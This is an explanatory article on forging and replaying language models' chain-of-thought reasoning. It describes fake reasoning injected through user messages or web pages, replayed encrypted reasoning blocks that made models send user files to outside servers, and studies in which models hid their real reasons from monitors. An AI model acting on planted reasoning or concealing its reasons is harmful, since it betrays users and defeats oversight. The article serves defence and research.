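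Anthropic's developer documentation page *Preserved thinking* advises anyone who removes injected text from a conversation to remove every later reasoning block as well, because the model may have taken up the injected idea in its own reasoning, where it would survive the deletion of the original text. The same page tells developers to use only tool results to pass along files that the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust. This labels the text correctly, but the model still has to respect the label.

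### Open models on private hardware

People who run an open model on their own computers assemble the model's input string themselves, which a provider would otherwise do. They can therefore write genuine tags, write the start of the reasoning section, or invent a template with no user section. A developer can't remove the ability to prefill from a model that people have already downloaded.

Panfilov and colleagues describe a harmless example of prefilled reasoning with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They gave it a physics problem about four photons in a ring of seven optical cavities and started its reasoning with the sentence Claude Opus 4.8 had used to start its own. Kimi K3 continued from that sentence, and its visible answer opened almost word for word like Claude's. The researchers were studying how similar the two models' reasoning is, so the prefilled sentence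 may not account for all of the likeness.

This freedom adds less to deliberate misuse than it may seem to, since anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. It matters more when a company hosts an open model for other people, because the company has to clean typed tags itself. If its server converts them into real ones, text on a stranger's web page can start a real reasoning section in the model's input, and even a model that reads its tags perfectly will treat the contents as its own reasoning.

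### Why a forgery still gets through

A garden centre might run a chatbot on a hosted model and use the system message to tell it to discuss only plants. A customer could then ask for a lemon cake recipe and add a paragraph in the style of the model's private notes, arguing that the recipe is allowed because lemons grow on trees.

The provider's software finds no typed tags to break up. The last message is the user's, so there is no prefilled answer to reject. The request contains no reasoning block, and this is the first turn, so there is no old reasoning to discard. Every check gives the correct result because the customer has written only where customers are supposed to write. If the model mistakes the customer's paragraph for its own thinking, it gives the customer the recipe.

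A forger could put the same paragraph of fake reasoning on a web page that the chatbot looks up for another user. The forger would then need neither an account with the provider nor access to a reasoning field.

The original experiments worked within these limits, delivering each forgery in a single user message or tool result, with no access to the model's weights and no second attempt. The attack worked on models including o4-mini, which did not accept prefill in the July tests. Ye and colleagues write that an attacker still controls the style of the text even though the provider controls the tags.

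The limits do stop other attacks. Without prefill, an API customer can no longer write the first half of a harmful answer and have the model finish it. Attackers who use malicious web pages could never prefill an answer, so removing the feature doesn't affect them.

Any future defence based on role perception, including the remedy Ye and colleagues want, can work only if providers keep control of the reasoning tags, so tag cleaning and protected reasoning fields matter here too. If outsiders could write inside genuine tags, a model with perfect role perception would still accept their text as its own reasoning, because it would judge the text's role by its tags.

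## Training models to reject forged reasoning

The API limits don't stop a well-placed forgery, so the model itself has to reject it. OpenAI had trained its 2025 models to rank sources by authority and follow safety rules, but forged reasoning often worked despite this training.

### The training that the attack got past

Models learn to rank system, user and tool text through instruction-hierarchy training, which OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace proposed in 2024. A developer creates training conversations in which two sources conflict, for example when a web page contains an order the user never gave, and rewards the model for obeying the higher-ranked source. With enough examples, the model should also handle conflicts it has never seen.

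The ranking of sources only helps if the model correctly identifies where each piece of text came from. Reasoning is also hard to place in the ranking, because the model uses it to decide which source to follow. If a model mistakes a forged passage for its own reasoning, it treats the conflict between sources as already resolved.

Deliberative alignment, a method used to train gpt-oss and o4-mini, has two stages. In the first, a model receives requests together with the relevant safety rules and writes reasoning that cites the rules before it answers. The developer keeps the good examples, deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the edited examples, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers many requests, a grader with access to the rules scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more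 likely.

A model trained this way works out whether the rules allow a request and then acts on its conclusion. During training the conclusion is always its own, so training does little to teach it to check where a conclusion came from. A forger can exploit this by supplying the conclusion. This is probably only part of the explanation, since the attack also worked on models from three Chinese developers.

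For the GPT-5 family, OpenAI added safe-completion training. Earlier safety training mostly taught models to decide whether to answer a request. Safe-completion training grades the answer itself, penalising harmful details and rewarding safe answers for being helpful. This trains the model to leave out dangerous details even after it has decided to help, so forging that decision should achieve less. This may help explain the attack's lower success rates on these models. The training wasn't a response to the contest entry, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, while the contest was still open.

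### Training a model to overrule bad reasoning

A more direct method is to plant bad reasoning during training and reward the model for recovering from it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this at Meta in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first posted that October, five months before the CoT Forgery preprint. They say they were motivated by a different attack, in which other researchers got past a model's safety training by prefilling the start of its reasoning with a short phrase.

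Researchers first measured how readily models follow another model's reasoning. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related open models and had the other four continue it. On the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, the four models' average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%. When the opening came from the safest model instead, the average for the other four rose from 44% to 64%. The models apparently followed both safe and unsafe reasoning.

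The RECAP training method uses two kinds of planted passage. The model's reasoning begins with a passage that favours helping if the request is harmful, or one that favours refusing if the request is harmless but sounds dangerous. The model writes the rest, and its reward depends on the final answer, so it does well only if it abandons the planted reasoning. Using both kinds matters because a model trained only on the first kind could earn its reward by refusing everything.

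Peng and colleagues trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts, including 3,000 ordinary maths problems without planted passages. Safety scores averaged 12.3% higher on openly harmful requests and 21% higher on jailbreaks than after the same reinforcement learning without planted passages. Helpfulness on the harmless but alarming requests rose by 7.8%. The models kept their mathematical ability and used about as many tokens as before. The gains persisted under two attacks that the researchers designed against their own method, including one that repeatedly reset the model's reasoning.

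RECAP teaches a model to judge reasoning by its conclusion, regardless of who wrote it. This works when the request alone determines the right response, as with a request for a nerve agent recipe. It helps less when an agent comes across an instruction to upload a file, because the right response depends on whether the user asked for the upload. RECAP also planted passages in the model's real reasoning section, whereas CoT Forgery puts them in a user message or a web page. The jailbreak results suggest that some of what the models learned carries over to attacks in the user's message.

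### What changed by June 2026

Ye and colleagues predicted in their paper that further safety training would teach models to flag CoT Forgery, as it had with other jailbreaks. By June, according to the note in their write-up, leading closed models mostly resisted the attack, seemingly by detecting that the forged text didn't sound like their own thinking.

The resistance is something the researchers observed, although the note gives no success rates and doesn't name the models. The explanation is their inference, and several others would fit:

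- The model recognises the general pattern of the attack from its training.
- It refuses because the request is harmful, whatever the reasoning says.
- It correctly registers that the passage came from the user or a web page.
- A filter outside the model catches the request or the answer.

Experiments could distinguish between some of these explanations. If the model relies on style, forged reasoning should succeed more often when it imitates the model's style more closely, and the model should treat its own reasoning as suspect when it is rewritten in an unfamiliar style. If the model simply refuses harmful requests, forged reasoning should still influence its answers to harmless questions. The note reports none of these experiments.

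It also cites no developer's account of how the newer models were trained. OpenAI's part in judging the contest doesn't show that it trained models against the attack.

OpenAI has made a commitment that limits how it could train models to reject forged reasoning. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, repeats that the company will not apply optimisation pressure directly to its frontier models' chains of thought, meaning it won't reward or punish the reasoning itself. OpenAI could still train against forgeries by scoring only the answers, as RECAP does, and a model might learn to distrust its reasoning as a side effect.

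### The case against learned distrust

Ye and colleagues expect a defence based on suspicion to cause problems even when it works. A model without role perception cannot limit its suspicion to text from users and web pages, so it has to distrust everything that sounds like reasoning, including its own.

Training a model to reject forged reasoning is a brittle defence, because an attacker can keep revising a forgery until it no longer looks suspicious. The model also has to use part of its internal processing capacity to check whether its real reasoning is legitimate. And if it no longer reliably acts on its conclusions, its reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what it will do.

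The third objection matters because developers use models' reasoning to supervise them. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second system checks an agent's reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to delete files it should leave alone. This is most useful if the agent acts in line with its reasoning. If the agent concludes that it should leave the files alone and then deletes them, the monitor gets no warning.

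In a comment on LessWrong, charlescye wrote that he suspects heavy training against attacks makes models give less weight to roles in general. He also reported anecdotally that models which notice tampering with their own text seem to resist prompt injection better.

The objection depends on how much the reasoning could be trusted to begin with. Researchers knew well before CoT Forgery that models sometimes act for reasons missing from their chains of thought, and Ye and colleagues cite some of that work. If a model overrules its reasoning openly, by writing that an earlier step was wrong, a monitor can still read the correction. The objection is strongest when the model continues as if it accepted the reasoning and then acts differently.

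### Whether models notice inserted reasoning

If models resist forgeries because the style seems wrong, they should be able to detect text that someone inserted among their own words. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with harmless preferences, so that ordinary safety refusals wouldn't confuse the results.

The researchers began with 1,527 questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered consistently across seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option. They counted a model as resisting if it went back to its usual preference, and as detecting the insertion if it said, when asked afterwards, that someone else had inserted the text.

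Claude Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning 48.6% of the time. Its balanced detection accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered text, was 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It never disowned unaltered text in this test, so it caught about 35% of the insertions.

| | Said the text wasn't its own | Said the text was its own |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to its usual preference | 24% | 25% |
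| Followed the inserted reasoning | 11% | 40% |

Claude often resisted the inserted text without identifying it, and sometimes identified it but followed it anyway. Across all the models and kinds of insertion, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models became much better at detecting it, but their resistance to it showed little consistent change. Resistance depended mainly on whether the reasoning argued against the model's usual preference.

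This supports part of Ye and colleagues' inference, because style clearly helps some models recognise foreign text. But it also suggests that recognising it may not be what makes a model resist it. A model that usually refuses drug recipes might return to refusing, much as Claude returned to indie games. That would explain the resistance seen by June without any distrust of reasoning, although the preference test can't confirm this.

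The test is indirect evidence about CoT Forgery because the researchers placed the text in the model's own turn, whereas CoT Forgery places it in someone else's. They also couldn't write into the hidden reasoning of closed models, so they switched off the reasoning mode and put imitation reasoning in the visible answer.

Other results from Wang and colleagues support the criticism that detection is brittle. Their evaluation software had accidentally left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that the text wasn't its own. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models denied writing the messages. Models were also less likely to detect text that imitated their own responses. An attacker could presumably exploit this by copying the model's style more carefully.

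In a separate test of 14 models, the researchers replaced some assistant turns in ordinary conversations. Several models could distinguish the replacements from the originals when asked. When only told to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replacements, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. An attacker won't ask a model to check who wrote a passage, so scores from direct questioning probably overstate how well models are protected.

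Models may be able to tell forged reasoning from their own by cues other than style. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have planted in their activations. The models also showed some ability to distinguish their earlier internal states from text they had read. A model might therefore recognise its own reasoning from some trace of having produced it, which a forgery would lack. The experiments didn't test this with forged reasoning.

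Tests on agents that store notes from earlier work also suggest that suspicion fails against revised attacks. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested an existing defence, SENTINEL, against forged reasoning in such agents. SENTINEL cut the success rate of the basic attack from 100% to zero but gave almost no protection against reworded versions, which succeeded at least 98% of the time on GPT-4o with or without it. SENTINEL doesn't train models, so this is only indirect evidence of how a trained model would behave, but it illustrates the failure that Ye and colleagues predict.

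### What suspicion costs

Doubting a line of reasoning can be useful, because reasoning often contains mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) examined how nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters respond when someone alters their reasoning partway through a maths, science or logic problem.

The researchers took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, cut it off at one of five points and made one of seven changes. Some changes were harmless, such as adding a correct step from another model. Others introduced an invented fact, a wrong step or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The original model then continued from the altered text eight times. The researchers counted the model as robust if it reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts.

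Most models recovered nearly every time their reasoning was changed. They often wrote something like "wait", checked the change and returned to the problem. One model stopped at a correct step that another model had written, confirmed it and carried on. Expressions of doubt rose after most changes but returned to normal within about five sentences. This suspicion is much narrower than the kind Ye and colleagues fear, because the model questions one passage and keeps using the rest of its reasoning.

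Models wrote extra text to recover from altered reasoning, but the amount varied greatly. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models listed in the results wrote about 9 to 32% more reasoning than in their original attempts, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote almost five times as much. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph added between 53 and 665%. Ye and colleagues are concerned about the permanent overhead of checking unaltered reasoning, which this experiment didn't measure. RECAP's steady token use gives some reason to think that training a model to recover needn't make all its reasoning longer, but token counts don't measure how much internal capacity a model uses.

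Paraphrasing a model's reasoning without changing its meaning made the model express less doubt when it continued. Roughly 15% of sentences in normal reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 8% after the paraphrase. The paraphrase had removed the hesitant phrases, and the model continued in the more confident style. Accuracy also fell more consistently than after the other changes.

A model that rejected unfamiliar styles should have doubted the paraphrase more. These models doubted it less, so they probably hadn't learned the distrust that Ye and colleagues attribute to newer closed models. von Recum and colleagues suggest training models to maintain a suitable level of doubt and handle style changes better. That could help models correct mistakes in their reasoning, but it wouldn't help them identify who wrote it. The study also included no safety attacks, so it is only indirect evidence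 on the objection.

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of misplaced suspicion. Warning models in advance that someone might have inserted text made them better at detecting and resisting it, but also more likely to deny writing text that nobody had altered. In a separate test using records of software repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything it was shown, including most of its own successful work. These answers to questions about authorship show that suspicion can extend to genuine text, but they don't establish that Claude would ignore its own conclusions during a task.

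### Whether reasoning still predicts behaviour

Judging whether distrust has made a model's reasoning a worse guide to its behaviour requires knowing how closely models followed their reasoning beforehand. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in three open models in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked 50 questions with predictable answers, such as who the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century were, to which the models almost always included Einstein in their answer. They then inserted into the model's reasoning an instruction to leave out the expected item.

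The instruction came with either a hostile reason (a hatred of humans) or a more plausible one, such as that propagandists had misused Einstein's name. The researchers collected 100 answers per question in each condition, 45,000 in total. They also asked the models why they had omitted the item, and counted how often the models gave the inserted reason.

| Model | Item listed normally | Item listed after hostile reason | Item listed after plausible reason | Admitted hostile reason | Admitted plausible reason |
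|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasoning strongly affected the answers, even when the reason it gave was absurd. Someone monitoring that reasoning could usually have predicted that Einstein would be missing, but the model's later explanation would often have misled them, because the models tended to invent a respectable reason, such as covering a range of scientific fields.

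Hao and colleagues see this as systematic concealment, partly because activation patterns associated with deception and sycophancy were strong while the models gave their invented explanations. Ye and colleagues suggest a more innocent cause for similar behaviour in other models. Training rewards a model for using its reasoning to reach good answers but may never reward it for reporting that reasoning afterwards, so it may not learn to report it. In either case, asking a model to explain itself is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning.

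A smaller case study moved the same instruction to other parts of the input. The models described it as something the user wanted when it was in the user's message, and as part of the assistant's reasoning section when it was in the system message. They treated it as their own decision only when it was inside the real reasoning section. This is some evidence against the strongest version of role confusion, since the models didn't automatically claim first-person text from a user as their own. But the instruction was a blunt sentence rather than a careful imitation of the model's reasoning, so this was a much easier test than CoT Forgery.

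These models are a useful baseline because they readily followed text in their reasoning section. The results can't show what happens after a developer trains a model to reject forged reasoning. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after the training, and check how often its actions match reasoning it wrote itself.

OpenAI's March study examined the related risk that models might disguise their reasoning to deceive a monitor. The company built more than 13,000 tasks by pairing problems from existing tests with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a particular word. Across 13 models, the frontier ones followed the instructions between 0.1 and 15.4% of the time. They often noticed that they were breaking an instruction but still failed to follow it. The conference paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their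 Chains of Thought*, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate as 5% on instructions such as solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome".

Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning made models even worse at controlling their reasoning. One small open model's score for this control fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that struggles to leave out a word when asked would probably also struggle to hide a plan. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

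OpenAI's test bears only indirectly on Ye and colleagues' objection. They worry that a model might reason candidly and then disregard its conclusion, which the test would miss because it scores the reasoning without checking whether the model acts on it. OpenAI said it would report these scores in its system cards from GPT-5.4 Thinking onwards, alongside a measure of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. If training against forgeries does weaken the link between reasoning and action, the second measure is more likely to reveal it.

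## Signed reasoning blocks and the fixes of August 2026

By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had dealt with a flaw that let outsiders move a model's genuine reasoning into a conversation where it didn't belong. In CoT Forgery, by contrast, an outsider writes the reasoning and delivers it as ordinary text. Both attacks exploit a model's trust in its own reasoning, but the fixes were not a response to CoT Forgery, even though they came only weeks after it made the news.

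### Why customers hold the reasoning

Someone has to store a model's reasoning between requests, but some customers don't want the provider to keep anything. OpenAI's developer documentation mentions customers who switch off storage and organisations enrolled in zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes zero data retention as a promise not to retain prompts or responses after processing a request. A provider that keeps no copy has to get the reasoning back from the customer each time.

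Sending the reasoning as plain text would be simplest, but providers don't want outsiders to read it. Competitors could use it for distillation, or training one model on another's output. Reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains the steps as well as the result. It can also contain dangerous details that the model left out of its answer. In one test by Panfilov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 gave car makers harmless advice on preventing theft, while its hidden reasoning discussed the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

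Providers therefore encrypt each reasoning block before sending it, and decrypt it for the model when the customer returns it.

### What the encryption guarantees

No provider had published a detailed description of its encryption by July 2026, but the blocks behave like authenticated encryption, a standard method that hides a message and also exposes any tampering. To make a block, the provider computes

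(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, P)

P is the reasoning, and K is a secret key that only the provider has. N is a number the provider uses only once, so that encrypting the same reasoning twice gives different results. A is associated data, such as the model's name, which the method protects from changes but doesn't hide. The output is the encrypted reasoning C and an authentication code T, which depends on all the other values.

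When the block comes back, the provider uses K to check that T still matches N, A and C. If it does, the provider recovers P. If someone has changed even one character, T no longer matches and the provider rejects the block.

Anthropic uses the word "signature" loosely for the encrypted field. Anyone can check a true digital signature with a public key, whereas checking an authentication code requires the secret key.

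The check establishes that the provider issued the block and that nobody has altered it, but not that the block belongs in the conversation where it appears. Suppose a customer copies a block of Claude's reasoning about a tax return into a conversation about gardening. The block is still exactly as Anthropic issued it, so the code still matches. Sending a genuine block back in the wrong place is called replay. The check doesn't prevent replay unless the provider includes details of the conversation in A, which makes the check fail in any other conversation.

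### Green's discovery

The cryptographer Matthew Green came across signed reasoning blocks in May 2026 while setting up an agent that ran on Claude. He saw an error message about a signature on the model's thinking and wondered why anyone would need to protect a model's thoughts from tampering. He spent a weekend investigating and described the results in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026).

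Altering a block always produced an error, but OpenAI and Anthropic accepted unaltered blocks out of order, in new sessions and in sessions from a different account. Green inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers.

A provider could accept and decrypt a block without the model using it, and most of Green's replays had no visible effect. In one test, however, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one session, and Green replayed the block in a new session on another account. The model's answer included the number although nothing else in that session mentioned it, so the model had evidently read the block.

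Green then tried to extract secrets this way and mostly failed. If the model was originally instructed not to reveal something, it usually still withheld it after the replay. He described the project as mostly disappointing, but warned that a company running a public chatbot should make sure strangers can't insert reasoning blocks into its conversation data.

Green reported the replays to both companies, and also reported that the length of a model's hidden reasoning can leak information. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce his report, and his scripts reached it too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in either finding but said it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green thought this decision was fine, except that it relied on application developers, and he still urged both companies to make blocks unusable in other sessions and accounts.

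Some of OpenAI's systems already checked which account a block came from. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), of the software company LiteLLM, reported that in February OpenAI's API rejected blocks because they came from a different organisation, after their software had spread conversations across several API keys. In *Codex App*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports the same error after switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key. If the check covered only some routes into the API, that would explain both why Green succeeded and why OpenAI could not reproduce the result, but this is a guess.

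### Blocks that passed between models

On 10 August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues published a much more damaging version of the attack, which they had tested in July. They confirmed that signed reasoning blocks worked across sessions and users, and found that many also worked across models from the same provider.

| Provider | Which blocks the tested models could read in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every model could read every other model's blocks, except that only Claude Fable 5 could read Fable 5's |
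| OpenAI | The GPT-5.6 models could read each other's blocks and those of older models; GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini could read only their own |
| Google | Every Gemini model could read every other model's blocks |

This made it possible to extract hidden reasoning. Providers train their strongest models hard to keep their reasoning private, but the smaller, cheaper models have weaker safeguards. Instead of having to trick a strong model, the researchers gave its block to a weaker model, which had to decrypt the block to use it, and got the weaker model to copy out the contents.

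Only the providers have the original reasoning, so the researchers compared the length of each copy with the number of reasoning tokens billed. Across 120 programming problems per model, the typical copy had the same number of tokens as the provider had billed for. Between 82 and 89% of copies were within 5% of the billed length, according to Panfilov and colleagues' summary for the security company Snyk. Matching lengths don't prove that the words match, but they would be unlikely if the models were making the text up.

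The flaw also exposed private information that developers had published without knowing it. Developers often publish records of their sessions with AI agents, including encrypted blocks that they can't read and so can't check for private information. The researchers decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 published sessions and found 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, and 367 pieces of personal information. Much of the personal information belonged to invented people in benchmark tests, but real users' sessions contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Some of the private details from these sessions did not appear in the visible conversation. One common cause was that users had asked the agent to remove sensitive data, and the agent listed the data in its reasoning while working out what to remove.

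### Planting a thought

The paper's closest attack to CoT Forgery uses replay to insert an instruction. An attacker can't write a reasoning block directly, but can get a model to reason about a harmful instruction until the model accepts it, then save the genuine block that results. If someone else's model later receives that block, it may treat the conclusion as its own.

In their first demonstration, Panfilov and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a reasoning block from o4-mini. A user asked for a simple script, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one that also sent the user's file to an outside server, as the planted reasoning called for. In the second, the researchers planted a block from Claude Haiku 4.5 near the end of a long research session. When Claude Opus 4.7 resumed the session, it uploaded a file to an outside server every time it changed the file. These demonstrations show that the attack can work,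 but not how often it would.

The most likely victim is someone who downloads a stranger's half-finished session and continues it to avoid repeating hours of expensive work. This person would see no sign of the hidden instruction in the visible conversation, and a monitor that checks only visible text would miss it too. Simon Willison remarked that models seem to treat their own reasoning as "sacrosanct".

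CoT Forgery gets its text in by a different route and needs a different defence.

| | CoT Forgery | Replay of a planted block |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the text | The attacker | A model, at the attacker's prompting |
| Where the model receives it | In a user message or tool result | In its real reasoning section |
| Would role perception stop it? | Yes, if the model also gave the text no special authority | No, because the text really is in the reasoning role |
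| Would restricting blocks to their original conversation stop it? | No, because the attack uses no block | Yes |

Learning to recognise suspicious style probably wouldn't help much against replay either, since a model wrote the planted text in its normal style. GPT-5.6 Sol acted on reasoning from o4-mini, a much older model, which suggests it wasn't checking very carefully for its own style, though this is only one case.

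The extraction attack could also help forgers indirectly, because Panfilov and colleagues published examples of commercial models' hidden reasoning, and these examples remain available after the fixes. The advantage may be small, since CoT Forgery had already worked on o4-mini without leaked reasoning.

### What the providers fixed

The researchers told the providers about the flaw privately before publishing, and all the providers acknowledged the report. By the time the paper was published, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. The paper attributes this to changes the providers made after the disclosure.

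Green had reported the underlying weakness in May without getting this response. By the summer, the researchers could show real passwords and a cheap way to copy the reasoning of the providers' best models. They estimated that decoding 10,000 pieces of reasoning would cost about $720. This evidence of a threat to the providers' business as well as to their customers probably made the problem harder to ignore.

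Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of Panfilov's co-authors, writes in a summary for Snyk that the providers "largely" solved the problem by checking blocks more strictly. The summary gives the example of adding session information to a block so that it works only in the original conversation and with the model that produced it.

Anthropic's documentation doesn't entirely match this description. In December 2026, it still listed Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as able to read each other's blocks. The researchers had used Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 as a pair for extraction in July. If the attack no longer works on them, something other than a barrier between models must be stopping it. It could be an undocumented check, or a filter that detects attempts to copy out reasoning. Anthropic says it uses "enhanced distillation classifiers", which would fit the second explanation.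 Such a filter might not detect a planted instruction, because the instruction doesn't ask the model to reveal anything.

Anthropic's release notes for August list changes to prices, developer tools and company accounts, but no change to how the API checks reasoning blocks. Anthropic published the first rules on 1 September with Claude Fable 5.1. The setting that controls them has 1 August in its name, so Anthropic may have been working on them before the paper came out.

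The evidence that OpenAI's and Google's fixes worked is that the researchers could not repeat their attacks. Willison wrote on 11 August that the flaw appeared to be fixed, but he relied on the paper's statement and hadn't tested it himself. The failed repeats are good evidence that the providers blocked those particular attacks, but they don't show what a determined attacker could do with a revised version. The researchers also point out that encrypted reasoning can never be completely hidden, because some model always has to read it.

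Anthropic must have stopped other Claude models from reading Fable 5's blocks before the researchers ran their tests in July. That restriction is therefore older than any of these fixes, and the researchers' report can't have prompted it.

### Anthropic's rules since September

Anthropic extended its restrictions with each new model. The main addition was a prefix check, which compares everything before a reasoning block with what was there when Claude produced it. The content checked includes the system message, the list of available tools and all earlier messages. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the customer has set it to discard the block instead.

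| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Earlier models can't read its blocks; prefix check for accounts created from 31 August |
| 28 September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | Its blocks work only in the account that produced them, or a linked one |
| 7 October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | The same account restriction |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | Prefix check for every account, as well as the account restriction |

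Anthropic says it added the prefix check to prevent distillation, because a user could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. It says the account restriction is meant to protect private information in shared transcripts and to stop distillers from moving stolen transcripts to new accounts. Panfilov and colleagues described similar problems, but Anthropic doesn't mention their paper or CoT Forgery in its explanation.

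The prefix check should also make planted reasoning much easier to spot. An attacker can't move a block into an innocent-looking conversation if the block works only after the messages that produced it. They would have to leave the harmful instruction where the victim or a monitor could find it.

The other rules do more to keep reasoning secret than to keep planted reasoning out. An attacker extracts a strong model's reasoning by passing its block to a weaker model, and Anthropic's newer models prevent this. But both planted blocks in the August paper went the other way, from a weaker model to a stronger one. Anthropic still lets every Claude model read blocks from Haiku 4.5 and other older models, and the account restriction doesn't apply to those blocks. Anthropic's November release note describes the prefix check on Fable 5.2 in terms of blocks that Fable 5.2 or its sister model Mythos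 5.2 produced, so it is unclear whether the check would catch a planted block from an older model.

Starting with new accounts also makes more sense against distillation than against planted reasoning. Anthropic says it sees the most abuse from new accounts, because distillers use thousands of fake ones. With planted reasoning, the account that sends the block belongs to the victim, who may have been a customer for years. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, accounts opened before 31 August were still exempt from the prefix check in December.

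## Binding reasoning to its user, session and place

The code on a reasoning block shows that the provider made the block, but not which user, session or position it came from. Context binding makes the block valid only in that original context. In August 2026 Panfilov and colleagues proposed a design for context binding in an appendix to their paper on stealing reasoning.

### Checking the account

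In the simplest form of context binding, the provider writes the account's identifier into the associated data of every block. It knows which account sends each request because the customer has to log in or supply an API key. When a block comes back, the provider rejects it if the identifier doesn't match the account making the request. This requires no record of past conversations.

The check stops strangers from decoding the reasoning in someone else's published transcript. It would also stop the planted-instruction attack in its usual form, because the victim's account would be sending a block produced by the attacker's account. It does not stop a distiller from passing a strong model's block to a weaker one on the same account.

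Many people can also look like a single user to the provider, as when a shop runs a customer chatbot through one API account. If a flaw in the shop's software let customers insert blocks, which is the risk Green warned about, one customer's block would still pass the check in another's conversation.

These checks also disrupt some legitimate use. When OpenAI's organisation check broke LiteLLM's software in February, Kankute and colleagues had to label each reasoning block with the deployment that produced it and send follow-up requests to that deployment, even when this exceeded the usual rate limits. The forum user in *Codex App* who had switched logins tried pasting the old conversation into a new session, but lost detail. Another user suggested deleting the reasoning from the saved conversation.

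### The hash chain

An account check can't distinguish between two conversations on the same account. A provider could tie each block to the full transcript before it, but Panfilov and colleagues argue that this would break three legitimate customer practices: forking a conversation to try two continuations from the same point, compressing old turns into a summary to save space, and switching to a cheaper model partway through. They therefore propose tying each block only to its session and the block immediately before it.

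They do this with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and even a small change to the text gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. The proposed formula is

t(n+1) = H(user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H(t(n) ‖ salt2) ‖ salt1)

- H is the hash function, and ‖ joins its inputs end to end.
- user_id identifies the account, and session_id identifies the conversation.
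- n is the block's position in the conversation.
- salt1 and salt2 are extra values mixed into the outer and inner hashes. The paper doesn't specify how to choose them. If they were secret, outsiders couldn't test guesses about the reasoning against the resulting code, which the encryption doesn't hide.
- t(n) is the reasoning in block n, according to the paper's definition, but t(n+1) on the left is a hash.

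Separate letters remove the ambiguity. If R(n) is the reasoning in block n and L(n) is the link stored in that block's associated data, the formula becomes

L(n+1) = H(user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H(R(n) ‖ salt2) ‖ salt1)

This follows the paper's written definition of t(n). If t meant a link on both sides, the links would not depend on the previous block's contents.

### A three-turn example

Suppose Maya, using account M, plans a wedding dinner in session S. The model produces one reasoning block in each of three turns.

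| Block | What the turn is about | Link in the block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing a menu | H(M ‖ S ‖ H(start ‖ salt2) ‖ salt1) |
| 2 | Allowing for allergies | H(M ‖ S ‖ H(R(1) ‖ salt2) ‖ salt1) |
| 3 | Keeping to a budget | H(M ‖ S ‖ H(R(2) ‖ salt2) ‖ salt1) |

The first block has no predecessor, so the provider would need some fixed starting value, which the formula doesn't cover.

When Maya sends a fourth message, her software returns all three blocks. The provider decrypts block 1, hashes its reasoning together with M and S, and checks that the result matches the link in block 2. It then checks block 3 against block 2 in the same way.

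If Tom copies the conversation into his own account, the provider computes the links with his identifier instead of Maya's. They don't match, so it rejects block 2.

If Maya sends block 2 in a session about her tax return, the link again doesn't match, because the session identifier and the preceding block are both different. An attacker might copy the session identifier as well, since a provider that keeps no record of conversations may have to take it from the request. But they would also need to put block 1 in front of block 2.

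Compression can cause a genuine block to fail the check. Suppose Maya's software replaces the first turn with a short summary and discards block 1. The provider no longer has R(1), so it can't recompute the link in block 2. A strict check therefore rejects block 2, although block 3 still matches it.

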